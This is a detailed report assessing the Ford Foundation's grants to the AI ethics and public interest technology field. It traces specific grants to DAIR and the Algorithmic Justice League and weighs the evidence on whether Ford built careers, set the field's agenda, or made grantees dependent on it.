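# Assessments of the Ford Foundation's influence on the AI ethics and accountability field

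## Tracing what Ford paid for

The Ford Foundation is one of the largest private grantmakers in the United States. Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, started it in 1936 with $25,000. It later sold its stake in the Ford Motor Company and has no tie to the company. According to *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* (Lake, 2026), it has an endowment of $18 billion and more than 2,300 grantees, and expects to award about $700 million in 2027. Ford calls itself a social justice foundation. From 2015 its previous president, Darren Walker, organised its giving around inequality. Most of the grants relevant here date from his presidency, before the new strategy of October 2026.

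Some of Ford's money goes to researchers, advocates, journalists and lawyers who study and contest the harms that algorithms and AI do now, such as bias and surveillance. This report calls them the "AI ethics and accountability field". A well-known example of the field's work is the 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of a risk score used in American criminal courts, which wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) recounts that institutions quickly followed, with the AI Now Institute opening at New York University in 2017 and the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing first meeting in February 2018. Green's term "tech ethics" also covers the principles and ethics boards that technology companies set up for themselves, which this report does not count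 as part of the field.

Ford has done much of its giving in this area under a broader label, public interest technology (PIT). The term covers technical work for the public good in nonprofits, government and universities. By Ford's definition, a "technologist" can be an engineer, lawyer, artist, activist or member of a community where a technology is deployed. *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community* (Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers, 2025), a study by staff of the Center for Democracy and Technology, adds that PIT may or may not include open-source software, nonprofit IT and internet standards, depending on who defines it. A PIT grant may therefore have nothing to do with AI, so a total for PIT is a poor measure of what Ford spent on AI ethics.

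### The main commitments, 2011 to 2022

The earliest item is a standing group, now called the Civil Rights, Privacy and Technology Table, in which civil rights organisations and technologists work out shared positions. Knodel and colleagues date it to 2011 and name Ford as its founder. On its strategy page, the Ford Foundation names the education fund of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, as the convener. Neither account gives a sum. In 2014 the group issued its *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*, which Ford regards as the basis for later efforts against bias in automated decisions. This was early, since an analysis that Green cites counted 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which two appeared in 2014 and 16 in 2018. Ford also credits the group with Google's ban on targeted ads for payday loans and with city and state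 bans on facial recognition, but these are a funder's claims about its own grantees, and the strategy page offers no evidence that the group's work led to the bans.

In February 2015 Ford joined the MacArthur, Knight, Open Society and Mozilla foundations in the NetGain Partnership to fund work on technology and society. A year later the five announced $18 million for public interest technology. Only $1.25 million of this was joint funding, in five grants, according to Open Society Foundations' *Five Major Foundations Announce Groundbreaking Plans to Develop Public Interest Technologists*. The other $17 million or so consisted of grants that the foundations had already made separately while they explored the subject. Nobody published Ford's share of either part. The joint grants went to projects such as a fellowship that places technologists in Congress and a Harvard research network, according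 to Philanthropy New York's *Ford, Open Society and Others Join in Support of Public Interest Tech*. Neither is strictly an AI project. Knodel and colleagues, writing nine years later, nevertheless describe the whole $18 million as funding streams that the foundations established in 2016.

The Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN) followed in 2019, with support from Ford, the Hewlett Foundation and New America, the Washington think tank that hosts it. Its members, from Miami Dade College to Stanford, develop courses, research and career paths in public interest technology. The first round of grants totaled $3.1 million, and in November 2020 New America's *Public Interest Technology Gets a Boost* (2020) announced 25 more grants, worth nearly $4 million.

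The largest single item is the PIT Catalyst Fund, at $50 million for 2020 to 2022. Ford's strategy page gives the fund's name, amount and years but doesn't list the recipients. Elsewhere, Ford says it has committed over $100 million to public interest technology since 2016. If that total includes the Catalyst Fund, the fund makes up as much as half of it.

The Catalyst Fund figure comes from an undated "portfolio snapshot" of Ford's Technology and Society programme. The snapshot lists an annual budget of $14 million, $7 million of international money, the $50 million fund, a BUILD budget of $38 million, 27 BUILD grantees and 118 grantees in total. BUILD was Ford's scheme of flexible five-year grants to strengthen organisations. Pollard (2026) reported in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more* that Ford has since closed BUILD as a separate programme.

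The four sums add up to $109 million, but this does not confirm Ford's figure of "over $100 million" for PIT, because the sums cover different periods and may overlap. The $14 million is for one year and the $50 million for three, while the period of the BUILD budget is unstated. The $7 million may be part of the $14 million or an addition to it, and the 27 BUILD grantees are presumably among the 118. Even a correct total would overstate the spending on AI, because the programme also funds work on broadband access, net neutrality and free expression.

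Ford's figures for 2023 are firmer because they have a date and a count of grants. The Ford Foundation's *Grants Database* page lists $49.4 million for Technology and Society in 109 US grants and $7.4 million in seven international ones, together about 9 per cent of the $609 million that Ford awarded that year. Ford warns that some of this funding overlaps with other programmes. The combined total is about four times the "annual budget" in the snapshot. The programme may have grown a great deal, but more likely its core budget was only part of what it gave away.

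### How to follow a single grant

Totals of this kind cannot show how much any one organisation relied on Ford. That requires looking at individual grants, and the obvious place to start is Ford's online database, which lists each grant's recipient, purpose, amount, approval date, start and end dates, and type.

Ford's grants database shows only active grants, from the first payment until the recipient has met all its reporting duties, according to the foundation's *Grants database FAQs*. An earlier version of the database page offered every grant since 2006. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that Ford never made the grant. Ford can also change a grant's amount after approving it. It approved $400,000 for the Center on Race and Digital Justice in November 2023 and added $200,000 the following July, so the original figure understates the grant.

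The second record is Form 990-PF, the annual return that American private foundations file with the tax authorities. Ford posts its returns from 2011 onwards. The column for charitable disbursements in each return is on a cash basis, so it shows what Ford paid out that year, whereas the database shows what Ford approved. A three-year grant can be one line in the database and several payments across several returns, so adding the two records together would count the same money twice.

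Recipients also publish disclosures, but some are more useful than others. Data & Society, a New York research institute in the field, has separate sections for supporters and finances in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). A list of names shows who gave, but not how much the institute would lose if one of them left.

Some of Ford's money can't be traced even with all three records. Some is regranted, meaning that it reaches its final recipient through an intermediary or a pooled fund. Ford's fund for disability and technology, for instance, runs through another grantmaker, Borealis Philanthropy. Joint announcements can also obscure Ford's share. When New America, Ford and Hewlett announced the 25 university grants of 2020, they didn't say who paid for what. The AI Now Institute has a direct grant from Ford of $367,500, approved in November 2025, which anyone can look up. It also has $500,000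 from Humanity AI, a pooled fund, but Ford's portion of that grant isn't visible.

Some grants go to a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that receives and manages money for a project with no legal status of its own. Ford's database lists these grants under the sponsor's name. Searching the grantees for the project's name may therefore find nothing, while searching for the sponsor will turn up money for several unrelated projects.

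### Two worked examples

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after being forced out of Google, to study AI's effects on marginalised groups without the industry's influence. DAIR's launch announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), named Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center and Open Society as funders but gave no amounts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) put the initial funding at $3.7 million and added a fifth funder, the Rockefeller Foundation.

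Ford's database lists its grant under DAIR's fiscal sponsor, Code for Science and Society. The Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records $1 million from October 2021 to March 2024, for the institute as a whole rather than for one agreed study. The grant's type is "Social Bond", a reference to the bonds that Ford sold in 2020 to expand its giving during the pandemic. The MacArthur Foundation's *Code for Science and Society* page shows a similar grant in 2021, of $1 million in flexible support over two years. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) gives its contribution, announced in March 2022, as nearly $200,000. That leaves about $1.5 million for Kapor and Open Society together, and the split between them is not clear from the public record.

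Ford supplied about 27 per cent of DAIR's launch money, the same share as MacArthur, so crediting Ford with the full $3.7 million overstates its contribution nearly fourfold. Counting only the launch grant, however, leaves out three later ones. In August 2023 Ford gave $1.1 million under the same title as the first grant, *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. In April 2025 it gave $1.25 million as *General Support*, the first of these grants to list DAIR itself as the recipient. Three months later it approved $1 million for a cooperative of African language-technology start-ups, titled *Core support for the Huniki Federation initiative*. The four listed grants total $4.35 million. MacArthur's visible grants to DAIR total $2.25 million, including $800,000 listed under 2025 on the MacArthur Foundation's page *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research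 Institute*.

According to these grant records, Ford went from one of two equal backers to the larger of the two. Ford's share of DAIR's budget cannot be calculated from them, because they leave out the other funders and whatever DAIR earns or raises elsewhere.

InfluenceWatch's *Code for Science and Society* profile lists $1.25 million from MacArthur for DAIR in 2023, based on the same MacArthur page as it stood in October 2024. That page now lists $450,000 for 2023. The $800,000 difference matches the 2025 grant, and the most likely explanation is that MacArthur moved the unspent money when DAIR left its sponsor. Adding the 2025 grant to the old 2023 figure would count that $800,000 twice.

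Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) is harder to trace. Joy Buolamwini, whose research with Gebru exposed racial and gender bias in facial-recognition tools, runs the league, which combines research, art and advocacy. The Chronicle reported in July 2023 that it had received at least $1.9 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Mozilla. Unlike the $3.7 million for DAIR's launch, which was a fixed total, this figure is a minimum accumulated over several years, and the Chronicle did not break it down.

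Ford's database shows part of what the foundation paid for. It has four entries titled *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League*, with three different recipients. Ford gave $212,000 in June 2019 and $121,330 in April 2020 through a company called YarnLabs, then $570,000 in May 2021 through the New Venture Fund. These three grants, all made before the Chronicle's article, total $903,330, a little under half of the $1.9 million. Because the $1.9 million is a minimum, Ford's true share was probably lower. In August 2023, a month after the article, Ford approved another $1.33 million through Code for Science and Society. That was more than its three earlier grants combined, and it brought Ford's recorded total to $2,233,330.

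Ford grants for DAIR, the league and the Center on Race and Digital Justice are listed under Code for Science and Society, but a search for that name alone would miss the league's first three grants.

### Who has assessed the grants

Grant records show what Ford paid, but whether the money shaped the field is a matter of judgement. Most people who have judged this had some stake in the answer.

Ford funded or helped to produce several of the reports that it lists on its own PIT page. The best known is Ford Foundation's *A Pivotal Moment* (2016), which NetGain released together with the $18 million announcement. It draws on 60 interviews, and in its acknowledgements it credits programme staff from Ford and seven other funders with informing the "shape and direction" of the research. It is good evidence of what the funders wanted to build, but it came too early to be more than weak evidence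 of whether they succeeded.

The trade press is somewhat more detached. The Chronicle of Philanthropy discloses that it receives financial support from Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, three of the five funders in its DAIR story. There is no sign that this affected the numbers, and the two largest shares that can be checked fit within the article's total. But the article only surveys who gives to what and quotes funders and grantees. It does not test the effect of the grants.

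Knodel and colleagues represent a different group, the practitioners. They interviewed leaders of civil society organisations and held a roundtable, and they acknowledge that the vagueness of public interest technology (PIT) is a problem for it. They also work in the profession they describe, and they conclude, among other things, that it needs more attention from philanthropy. Their evidence concerns PIT and its funders generally, and Ford appears in the history as a founder and backer.

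Scholars have written little about Ford specifically. Green's article is one of the fuller accounts of the field's institutions, but it has only one sentence on Ford and MacArthur, which says that they have begun making grants in tech ethics. Its criticism is limited to the influence of companies.

Political critics have said more about Ford, but hardly any of it concerns AI. InfluenceWatch, which compiles profiles of nonprofits, labels the funders of Code for Science and Society "left-of-center". It is useful here because it preserves old grant figures. Pollard recounts that in 2021 JD Vance, now vice president, called Ford and other foundations "cancers on American society". Vance was attacking large progressive foundations in general and made no checkable claim about algorithms.

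No independent evaluation of Ford's AI grants seems to be public. Ford's list of PIT reports doesn't include one, and none of the works above comes close. Such an evaluation would be done by outsiders with access to the grant files, and would compare the organisations Ford funded with similar ones it turned down.

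## Judging whether the money built institutions and careers

Ford and its partners have argued for a public interest technology profession largely by pointing to public interest law, in which lawyers represent people and causes that the market for legal services neglects. Ford put large sums into that field in the late 1960s and the 1970s. When PIT-UN launched in 2019, New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, said the network would build public interest technology much as "the country" had built public interest law a generation earlier, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Force for Good*. The stronger version of the claim credits Ford rather than the country, holding that Ford created one profession fifty years ago and has now created another.

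### The public interest law precedent

*Here to There* (2018), a memo by the Washington firm Freedman Consulting, is the fullest statement of the comparison. Ford commissioned it, as the foundation acknowledges in *Building a new field of Public Interest Technology*. Freedman begins by asserting that public interest law exists today thanks to Ford's support, then lists what Ford did. It financed three studies that explained why public interest law firms were needed and how to pay for them. It founded the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Native American Rights Fund. It paid for law school clinics, where students work on real cases. It also supported pilot legal aid projects that became the model for a federal programme, which several of the pilots' leaders went on to develop.

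The same history shows that Ford had much to build on. Legal aid organisations dated from the late 1800s, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the NAACP's legal defence fund were already litigating, and the civil rights movement had created a demand for lawyers. The federal government then paid for legal services nationwide.

Freedman measures success mainly by the growth in public interest law centres, from about 92 to more than 1,000 by 2000. But the memo dates the 92 in two ways, citing the same page of the same 1977 article for both. In one place it is the number of centres at the time of Ford's studies, and in another it is the number before Ford began investing. If the first is right, the 92 probably include centres that Ford had helped to start. If the second is right, a sizeable field existed before Ford arrived. In either case, the figures don't show how much of the growth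 Ford caused.

Freedman finds six parallels between law at that time and technology today: public momentum, a market that undersupplies the work, uncertain long-term funding, needs across many subjects, a lack of diversity, and young professionals who want meaningful jobs. Most of these would apply nearly as well to investigative journalism.

The seven differences between lawyers and technologists matter more. Lawyers need a degree, while technologists have no standard credential and learn their skills in many places. Lawyers routinely deal with government, and governments understand what lawyers do. A lawyer's daily work touches on justice, whereas a technologist can ignore the social effects of the work and still do the job. Lawyers can also move fairly easily between private firms and public service, and they had nearly 100 independent organisations to work for. Freedman could name few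 equivalents in technology besides Code for America.

These differences concern what turned Ford's law grants into careers. A student who liked clinic work could qualify as a lawyer, find an employer and later return to private practice. The precedent is therefore good evidence that a foundation can speed up the growth of a profession that already has schools, credentials and employers, but weak evidence that grants can supply all three. Freedman concedes that the analogy "requires nuance".

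Ford has acted on some of the memo's advice. Freedman recommended working with technology companies, as the bar association had worked with large law firms. Ford later helped produce Clarice Chan's paper on bringing technical talent into government. Chan had taken leave from Microsoft for a White House fellowship. Freedman also recommended investing in education, which Ford did mainly through PIT-UN.

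### What the university network produced

PIT-UN grew from 21 member institutions in 2019 to 63 in 2023, according to *Public Interest Technology University Network* (2023) by Siegel Family Endowment, one of the network's funders. Membership was still about 63 in 2024, but the network had paused admissions until 2025, so the lack of growth doesn't show that interest had fallen.

By late 2023 PIT-UN had awarded more than $15 million to over 145 projects, an average of roughly $100,000 each. But its annual rounds shrank from nearly $4 million in 2020 to $2.3 million in 2022, according to PIT-UN (2023). In 2024 ten projects shared just under $1 million, according to New America's *The Public Interest Technology University Network*.

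Ford does not deserve all the credit for this. San José State University, a member, lists Ford, Hewlett, the Mastercard Impact Fund, Schmidt Futures and Siegel as supporters.

The grants paid for clinics, a degree program and career events. Princeton, Ohio State, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Olin College of Engineering created clinics where students do technical work for local governments and community groups, according to New America's *Building Ethics in Public Interest Technology*. The network's director, Andreen Soley, reported in *From the desk of PIT-UN's Director, Andreen Soley* that Arizona State University had started a master's degree whose first students were due to graduate in December 2021. In October 2023, six universities held career events that drew nearly 1,400 students and more than 150 employers.

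All of these are outputs, the things the grants bought directly. Outcomes are the changes that the outputs were supposed to bring about, such as graduates who are still working in the field five years later, or a policy that changed. New America gives the attendance at a career fair, for example, but not the number of people who got jobs through it. Soley, too, told Siegel that the numbers were only part of the story. Siegel's case study lists what the network's leaders would count as "structural" impact, including students who call themselves public interest technologists and look for careers to match, and partnerships that form without the network's help, but it gives no figures for either.

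Jenny Toomey, who directed Ford's Catalyst Fund, said in Inside Philanthropy's *Can Philanthropy and Government Work Together to Drive Socially Responsible Tech?* that universities would make the training permanent if funders could "actually prove" that it gave technologists more job options. The article appeared years after Ford had set up the fund, and funders still lacked that proof.

*Public Interest Technology University Network* (Lusk 2021), a Boston University report, has the best data on the network. Of the 43 institutions that were then members, 42 answered a survey, and Lusk's team also searched public sources for relevant activity. They found more than 1,300 programmes, initiatives and resources. A good deal of this activity had probably grown up independently, so the total should not be read as the network's achievement. The team deliberately defined relevant activity broadly,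 including student clubs and podcasts, and hardly any of the programmes and institutes used the term "public interest technology". Soley said of the period before the network, "Faculty members were already doing the work." According to Soley, they lacked backing from university leaders and a way to find each other.

Lusk's results also suggest how close the network's work is to AI ethics. Three-quarters of respondents named AI or machine learning as a main technical focus, and 71 per cent named racial or social justice as a main public interest focus. Yet the team found only 11 programmes with "justice" in their names and three that mentioned race or racism. Half the respondents strongly agreed that their institution encouraged careers in the private sector, while 37 per cent said the same of the public sector.

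Lusk judged that members were "overly reliant" on PIT-UN for funding. Nearly three-quarters named it as a source of funding for this work, more than named any other source. PIT-UN paid for the study and its staff contributed to it, so the unflattering findings are more credible than the enthusiastic ones.

Five years later one of the funders reached a similar view. The consultancy Bridgespan Group's *Public Interest Technology in the Age of AI* (2026) is an interview with two Siegel executives, Katy Knight and Joshua Elder. Knight credits Darren Walker, then Ford's president, with a "seminal" moment in 2018, when he "brought everyone together". Elder recalls that universities collaborated because the funders attached money to joint projects and student challenges. "That worked," Elder says. "But it wasn't sustainable." Neither gives numbers, and both have reason to think well of a field they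 spent a decade funding. They had less reason to admit a failure than to offer praise, so the admission deserves more weight. It also concerns collaboration among universities, the kind of change the network needed to outlast its grants.

Government money is uncertain evidence that the field had won support beyond its founders. The US National Science Foundation started a $16 million programme for responsible technology design, which Inside Philanthropy called the government's validation of the field, but Ford and four other private funders paid for part of it. New America's *Executive Branch Announces $100M in New Funding for Public Interest Technology*, from 2024, reports a larger sum, but only the agencies' later spending could show what the announcement amounted to.

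### Who stayed in the work

Fellowships are a more direct way to create careers. Ford gave the Mozilla Foundation $3.39 million in 2015 and $1.5 million in 2018 for the Open Web Fellows, who worked as technologists inside civil society organisations. One fellow, Paola Villarreal, worked with lawyers at the ACLU of Massachusetts on cases that relied on drug tests by Annie Dookhan, a state chemist who had falsified results. More than 20,000 people had convictions that rested on Dookhan's work. According to an account on the Fund for Women's Equality's site, the partnership helped bring about the largest dismissal of wrongful convictions in American history.

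That is an outcome by any definition, but it is a single case. The lawyers still had to win in court, and the technical work was data analysis rather than a challenge to an algorithm. Ford ran a separate programme of technology fellows on its own staff, and when the first of them left, the foundation wrote that it looked forward to seeing how they would benefit. A later count of where the fellows went would be better evidence than the anecdotes.

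The study by Knodel and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology comes closest to asking practitioners about their careers. Knodel interviewed 11 senior people in May and June 2021, starting with the center's contacts and then following their recommendations. In August 2023 the team held a roundtable of 20 people, 13 from civil society and three from philanthropy. Eight had already given interviews, and the organisers asked everyone to read a draft of the paper first, so the roundtable was more a discussion of the first findings than an independent check on them.

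Several interviewees said they were doing this work in the early 2000s, before it had the label or foundation money. One said that lawyers had developed "the whole public interest lens". Yet five years after Ford and its partners announced their $18 million, participants also wanted clearer career paths and more attention from philanthropy. One complained that there was still no good model for people who wanted to do this with their lives, asking, "What do you study? Where do you go after?"

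These two findings are compatible, since people can build careers without a funder and still find it hard to bring others in after them. But the study can't show whether Ford's money created careers, because every interviewee had at least ten years in the field by 2021 and so had started well before the $18 million announcement. Knodel and colleagues also acknowledge a "fundamental confirmation bias" because they spoke to nobody who had tried to enter the field and failed, or who had joined and then left. Those people could say most about what the career paths lacked.

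The center is also a Ford grantee. Ford Foundation's *General support to preserve and develop principles to protect the digital rights* records $366,000 from July 2019 to June 2021, a period that includes the interviews. Ford Foundation's *Core support to the worker justice and tech policy program* records $650,000 from February 2024 to January 2026, a period that includes the study's publication. Neither grant was specifically for the study, and the acknowledgements name the center as its only supporter. They also thank people for "reviewing and shaping our analysis", including Michelle Shevin, whom Inside Philanthropy identifies as a senior program manager at Ford. None of this discredits the finding that the work came before the money, which does not flatter Ford. The call for more philanthropy is easier to discount, since the center stood to gain from it.

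### What would have happened without Ford

Foundations try to pick people who are likely to succeed. A grantee's success might therefore mean that the grant worked, or only that Ford chose well. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the grant, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so the evaluator needs a proxy.

Rejected applicants are the most promising comparison group for judging fellowships and small university grants. An evaluator could follow applicants who narrowly won and narrowly lost for five years, then compare how many in each group were still in the field. If the two groups were alike at the start, the difference is a fair estimate of the grant's effect. The records may exist, because Mozilla analysed application data for *Open Web Fellows*, its report on the fellowship's first year. PIT-UN's first round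 would be less useful because apparently every member won a grant. Campus Technology's *Grants Fund Higher Ed Projects Using Technology for Public Good* (2019) reported that the round's 27 grants went to 21 institutions, and the network had 21 members at the time.

For organisations, the evaluator could compare the years before and after a grant, but would also need to look at similar organisations without the grant, because interest in AI was rising everywhere. If a grantee grew from 10 staff to 25 while similar organisations grew from 10 to 20, the grant's estimated effect would be five staff rather than 15. This method doesn't work for an organisation such as DAIR, which started with Ford's money and so has no earlier years to compare.

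The hardest comparison is between a whole field that had a funder like Ford and one that didn't. Public interest law can't be the field without one, since Ford funded it too. Universities outside PIT-UN, or countries where Ford gave little, would be better comparisons, although they differ from the network in many other ways. Nobody appears to have published any of these comparisons for Ford's technology grants.

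The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative spent about $23 million on 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022. Its money came from the investor Reid Hoffman, Luminate, and the Knight and Hewlett foundations, not from Ford. For their 2022 evaluation of the initiative, Etulain, Barry and Horváth of the research firm Caribou Digital reviewed more than 200 documents and conducted 30 interviews, 25 of them with grantees. Only eight of 37 grantees answered their survey.

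The evaluators did more than count publications. In a sample of 45 academic works, a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. Ten of the 39 grantees linked a specific change in policy or corporate practice to their work. Seven, which had received 6 per cent of the money, reported only outputs. The evaluators also checked what had lasted, and found that three university courses from the programme no longer seemed to be on offer.

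Most of the claims of impact came from the grantees, and there was no comparison group. The Initiative had also never written down how its grants were supposed to produce change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct this at the end. Nobody had defined the "community" either, so they found it nearly impossible to judge whether the programme had strengthened it. They advised other funders to settle the goals and measures before making grants.

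The evaluation also shows that other funders built parts of the same field, which bears on Ford's share of the credit. The Initiative helped fund the fairness and accountability conference as it grew from a small workshop into a stand-alone event. It gave early funding to The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology. It also paid for a policy lawyer at the ACLU of Massachusetts, which had hosted Villarreal. The ACLU of Massachusetts credited the lawyer's post with helping it win seven local bans on face surveillance. Some of these may be among the bans that Ford credits to its civil rights table.

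## Judging whether Ford set the agenda and made the field dependent

Critics of foundation money tend to combine three charges: that funders choose the words a field uses for itself, that they choose its subjects, and that grantees can't speak freely or can't survive without them. Each charge needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. For example, an organisation might write "public interest technology" on its application without changing its work, and another might keep its own vocabulary and research plans but still close within a year of losing its largest grant. Much of the existing evidence concerns foundations in general.

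### The field's terms

If Ford set the field's terms, people should have begun to describe their work in Ford's language after the money arrived, and people without foundation grants should have been slower to do so. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. The nearest substitute is *#MoreThanCode* (Costanza-Chock, Wagoner and colleagues, 2018), which asked people working with technology for social justice or the public interest what they call their work. The study included interviews with 109 people and focus groups with another 79, mostly in the United States.

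Ninety-six of the participants filled in a worksheet, circling the terms they identified with, crossing out those they thought didn't belong and adding any that were missing. Only 18 identified with "public interest technology", while 40 chose "free software", 37 "open data" and 28 "civic tech". Most participants had never heard of public interest technology, two years after Ford and its partners had announced $18 million for it. Some who knew the term described its community as mostly white, male, focused on Washington and "funder-driven". Participants objected most to "sharing economy" and "smart cities", rather than to "public interest technology".

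Participants who raised money for their projects consistently described private foundations as "frame-setters". One technology fellow at a youth nonprofit spoke of having to "jump through hoops" and wanted funders to give support "without controlling our framing and our analysis". Costanza-Chock and colleagues write in their summary that "some" practitioners felt pressure to frame their work in a certain way to get money, but in the main text they write "most". They give no count in either place, so it is hard to tell how common this pressure was. They also say that politicians and the people who write job advertisements influence how practitioners frame their work.

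There was pressure to use funders' language, yet the term Ford was promoting had not caught on. One explanation is that people used one vocabulary in funding applications and another among themselves. The co-founder of a media and organising nonprofit called this "code switching" and considered it a core skill. The new term did change how at least one person thought. A fellow at a national think tank began claiming to be a technologist when colleagues started working out what public interest technology meant, and would not have done so three months earlier.

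The label "public interest technology" had not spread far by 2021 either, when Lusk found that hardly any programmes in the university network used it. Funders and their allies have been much keener on it. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Putting the Public Interest in Front of Technology* calls public interest technology a "pioneering new field" through which Ford's technology programme had worked for more than a decade. The part of the field concerned with AI already had its own terms, such as "algorithmic accountability", which was one of the 252 terms that the *#MoreThanCode* worksheets produced.

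### The field's subjects

A funder influences what gets studied when a research group drops a project it had planned, or starts one it hadn't, because of what the funder wants. Draft applications, rejected proposals and candid interviews could reveal such changes. A rise in the number of papers on biased algorithms during the years of Ford's spending would not be evidence of them, because interest in AI was growing everywhere. One participant in *#MoreThanCode* described a similar case, in which a user-experience researcher left an open science project after its funder, a venture capitalist rather than Ford, insisted on work that didn't fit the project's vision.

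According to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program* (2025), Ford's former president Darren Walker recalled that programme officers were unenthusiastic about general operating support, which recipients may spend as they choose. They felt it took away the oversight and control they had with grants for specific projects. Walker said that general operating support rose from 20 per cent of Ford's grants in 2013 to 80 per cent by 2025. If that is right, Ford gave up much of its power to direct its grantees' work. However, the figures are Walker's own, given in his last week in the job, and they cover the whole foundation.

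The grants described earlier partly fit this account. Ford gave DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League core support, which they could use for whatever research they thought important. But its 2024 core support grant to the Center for Democracy and Technology covered only one programme, on worker justice and technology policy, so Ford had a say in the subject even if not in the individual projects.

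A funder that gives unrestricted money still chooses whom to support, and most of Ford's influence probably comes from that choice. Ford's programme teams picked the recipients of its five-year BUILD grants from among existing grantees, without an application process, according to Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over but its influence isn't* (2025). If Ford gives flexible money to a group that studies discrimination in hiring software and none to a group that studies the energy use of data centres, neither has to change its plans. But only the first can hire staff, and after ten years the field knows more about hiring software. Participants in *#MoreThanCode* thought that most of the money went to national organisations, organisations led by white men and those that framed their work in certain ways, but nobody has checked this against Ford's grants.

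In a 2022 interview, Lilly Irani, Alex Hanna and J. Khadijah Abdurahman, three critics of the technology industry, criticised funders from the left. They argued that funders shape who meets whom by assembling the "community" of critical technology scholars, and that events take up effort needed for organising. Money from the conservative philanthropy associated with the industrialist Charles Koch prompted the discussion, but their criticism was of funders in general.

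The funders' own accounts support the claim that they assemble the community. Katy Knight of the Siegel endowment, for example, praised Walker for having "brought everyone together" in 2018. Some university collaborations could not continue without funders' money, which suggests that parts of the community existed only while somebody paid for them. The claim about organising is harder to assess because it depends on what people would otherwise have done with the time. Some academics would surely have spent it writing papers.

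Conservative critics argue that foundations built the study of fairness in machine learning to put progressive politics into AI. The Ford Foundation does declare its commitment to "people pushed to the margins" on its home page, and it funds groups that share that aim. But "built" overstates Ford's role. In the following cases, Ford strengthened work that other people had started. Its first recorded grant for the Algorithmic Justice League dates from June 2019, a year after Buolamwini and Gebru published their study of facial-recognition tools and after the field's main conference first met. Funders other than Ford gave that conference early money. Gebru was already one of the best-known researchers in the field when Ford helped to launch DAIR.

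The civil rights table better supports the critics' argument that Ford put a political agenda into the debate over algorithms, because Ford founded it and its principles came so early. Critics would still have to show that the agenda influenced the systems themselves, which companies design and train. The closest evidence is Ford's claim that the table's work led Google to ban targeted ads for payday loans, but that concerns an advertising policy rather than the design of a system. A funder's politics also don't determine whether a finding is true. Anyone with the data can check whether a tool makes more errors on darker faces, regardless of who paid for the original study.

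A paper on algorithmic auditing in the Global South, published in July 2026, criticises philanthropic programmes for not requiring evaluation of the AI they fund. This criticism applies most directly to grants for building or deploying AI systems, whereas most of the Ford grants described here went to people who examine systems that others have built. But it is a problem for the view that funders should give money and not interfere, because a funder that attaches no conditions can't insist on an audit.

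### Whether grantees can survive and dissent

An organisation's dependence on Ford is better judged by what happens when the funding stops than by the share of its income that comes from Ford, since it may replace a large grant quickly or fail to replace a small one. Ford Foundation's *Technology and Society* (2021), a leaflet that dates the programme's portfolio snapshot to January of that year, describes Ford as "one of the few private foundations" working on the subject. Ford meant this as a recommendation, but it also gives some reason for concern, because it implies that grantees had few other foundations to turn to.

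An organisation with several funders can still depend on a small group of connected foundations. Defenders of foundation funding can point out that most organisations have several backers, and DAIR had five at its launch. But Ford and MacArthur supplied more than half of the money, and they and Open Society, another of the five, had all helped to found the NetGain Partnership. An organisation with this mix of funders might survive losing Ford but still be in serious trouble if large American foundations all turned to other subjects at once. Political pressure makes that more likely. *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers* (Pollard, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has withheld money from nonprofits and threatened them with investigations, and how progressive groups wondered whether the big foundations would keep supporting them.

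BUILD was Ford's most direct attempt to make grantees more resilient. It supported 574 organisations in 47 countries with five-year grants of roughly $2 million to more than $10 million, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, which receives money from Ford. It also provided consultants. Based on figures in the 2021 leaflet, fewer than a quarter of the Technology and Society programme's grantees had this kind of support.

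The Chronicle's main example is the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group whose donors used to lose interest whenever unemployment fell. Its first BUILD grant was $12 million over five years, more than its annual budget. It hired staff, including its first human resources team, and trained its board. Its assets rose from less than $14 million in 2016 to more than $26 million in 2024, thanks to grants from other foundations. Ford's staff began preparing it for the grant's end as soon as it received the money. A grant that reduces dependence should work this way. But the project is only one success, and it is not an AI organisation. A new research institute with no other donors to return to would find the same transition harder.

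Ford then ended BUILD in late 2025, as Walker was leaving, although the programme had done well in several independent evaluations. Walker said that it had done its work and that closing it would give the next president, Heather Gerken, room to decide what came next. Ford promised to pay everything it owed, including a remaining $130 million, and to help grantees through the transition. But Pia Infante of the Trust Based Philanthropy Project, which had received a one-year BUILD grant, heard the news "through the grapevine". Camille Emefa Acey, a consultant who helps organisations close down, asked in Devex, "Who do people call?" Five-year grants had given organisations time to prepare, but the decision to end the programme was still Ford's.

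The publication of *#MoreThanCode* is evidence that grantees can criticise Ford. Ford and NetGain helped to fund and advise the research, along with Mozilla and Code for America. Two of the researchers, Maya Wagoner and Berhan Taye, worked on it partly through fellowships that Ford ran with Mozilla. Yet Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed "Funders control the frame" among their main findings. They also reported that a few practitioners explicitly rejected "public interest technology", the label that Ford was spending millions to promote. They faulted Code for America and the Knight Foundation, another founder of NetGain, for failing to track or publish demographic data about their staff or grantees.

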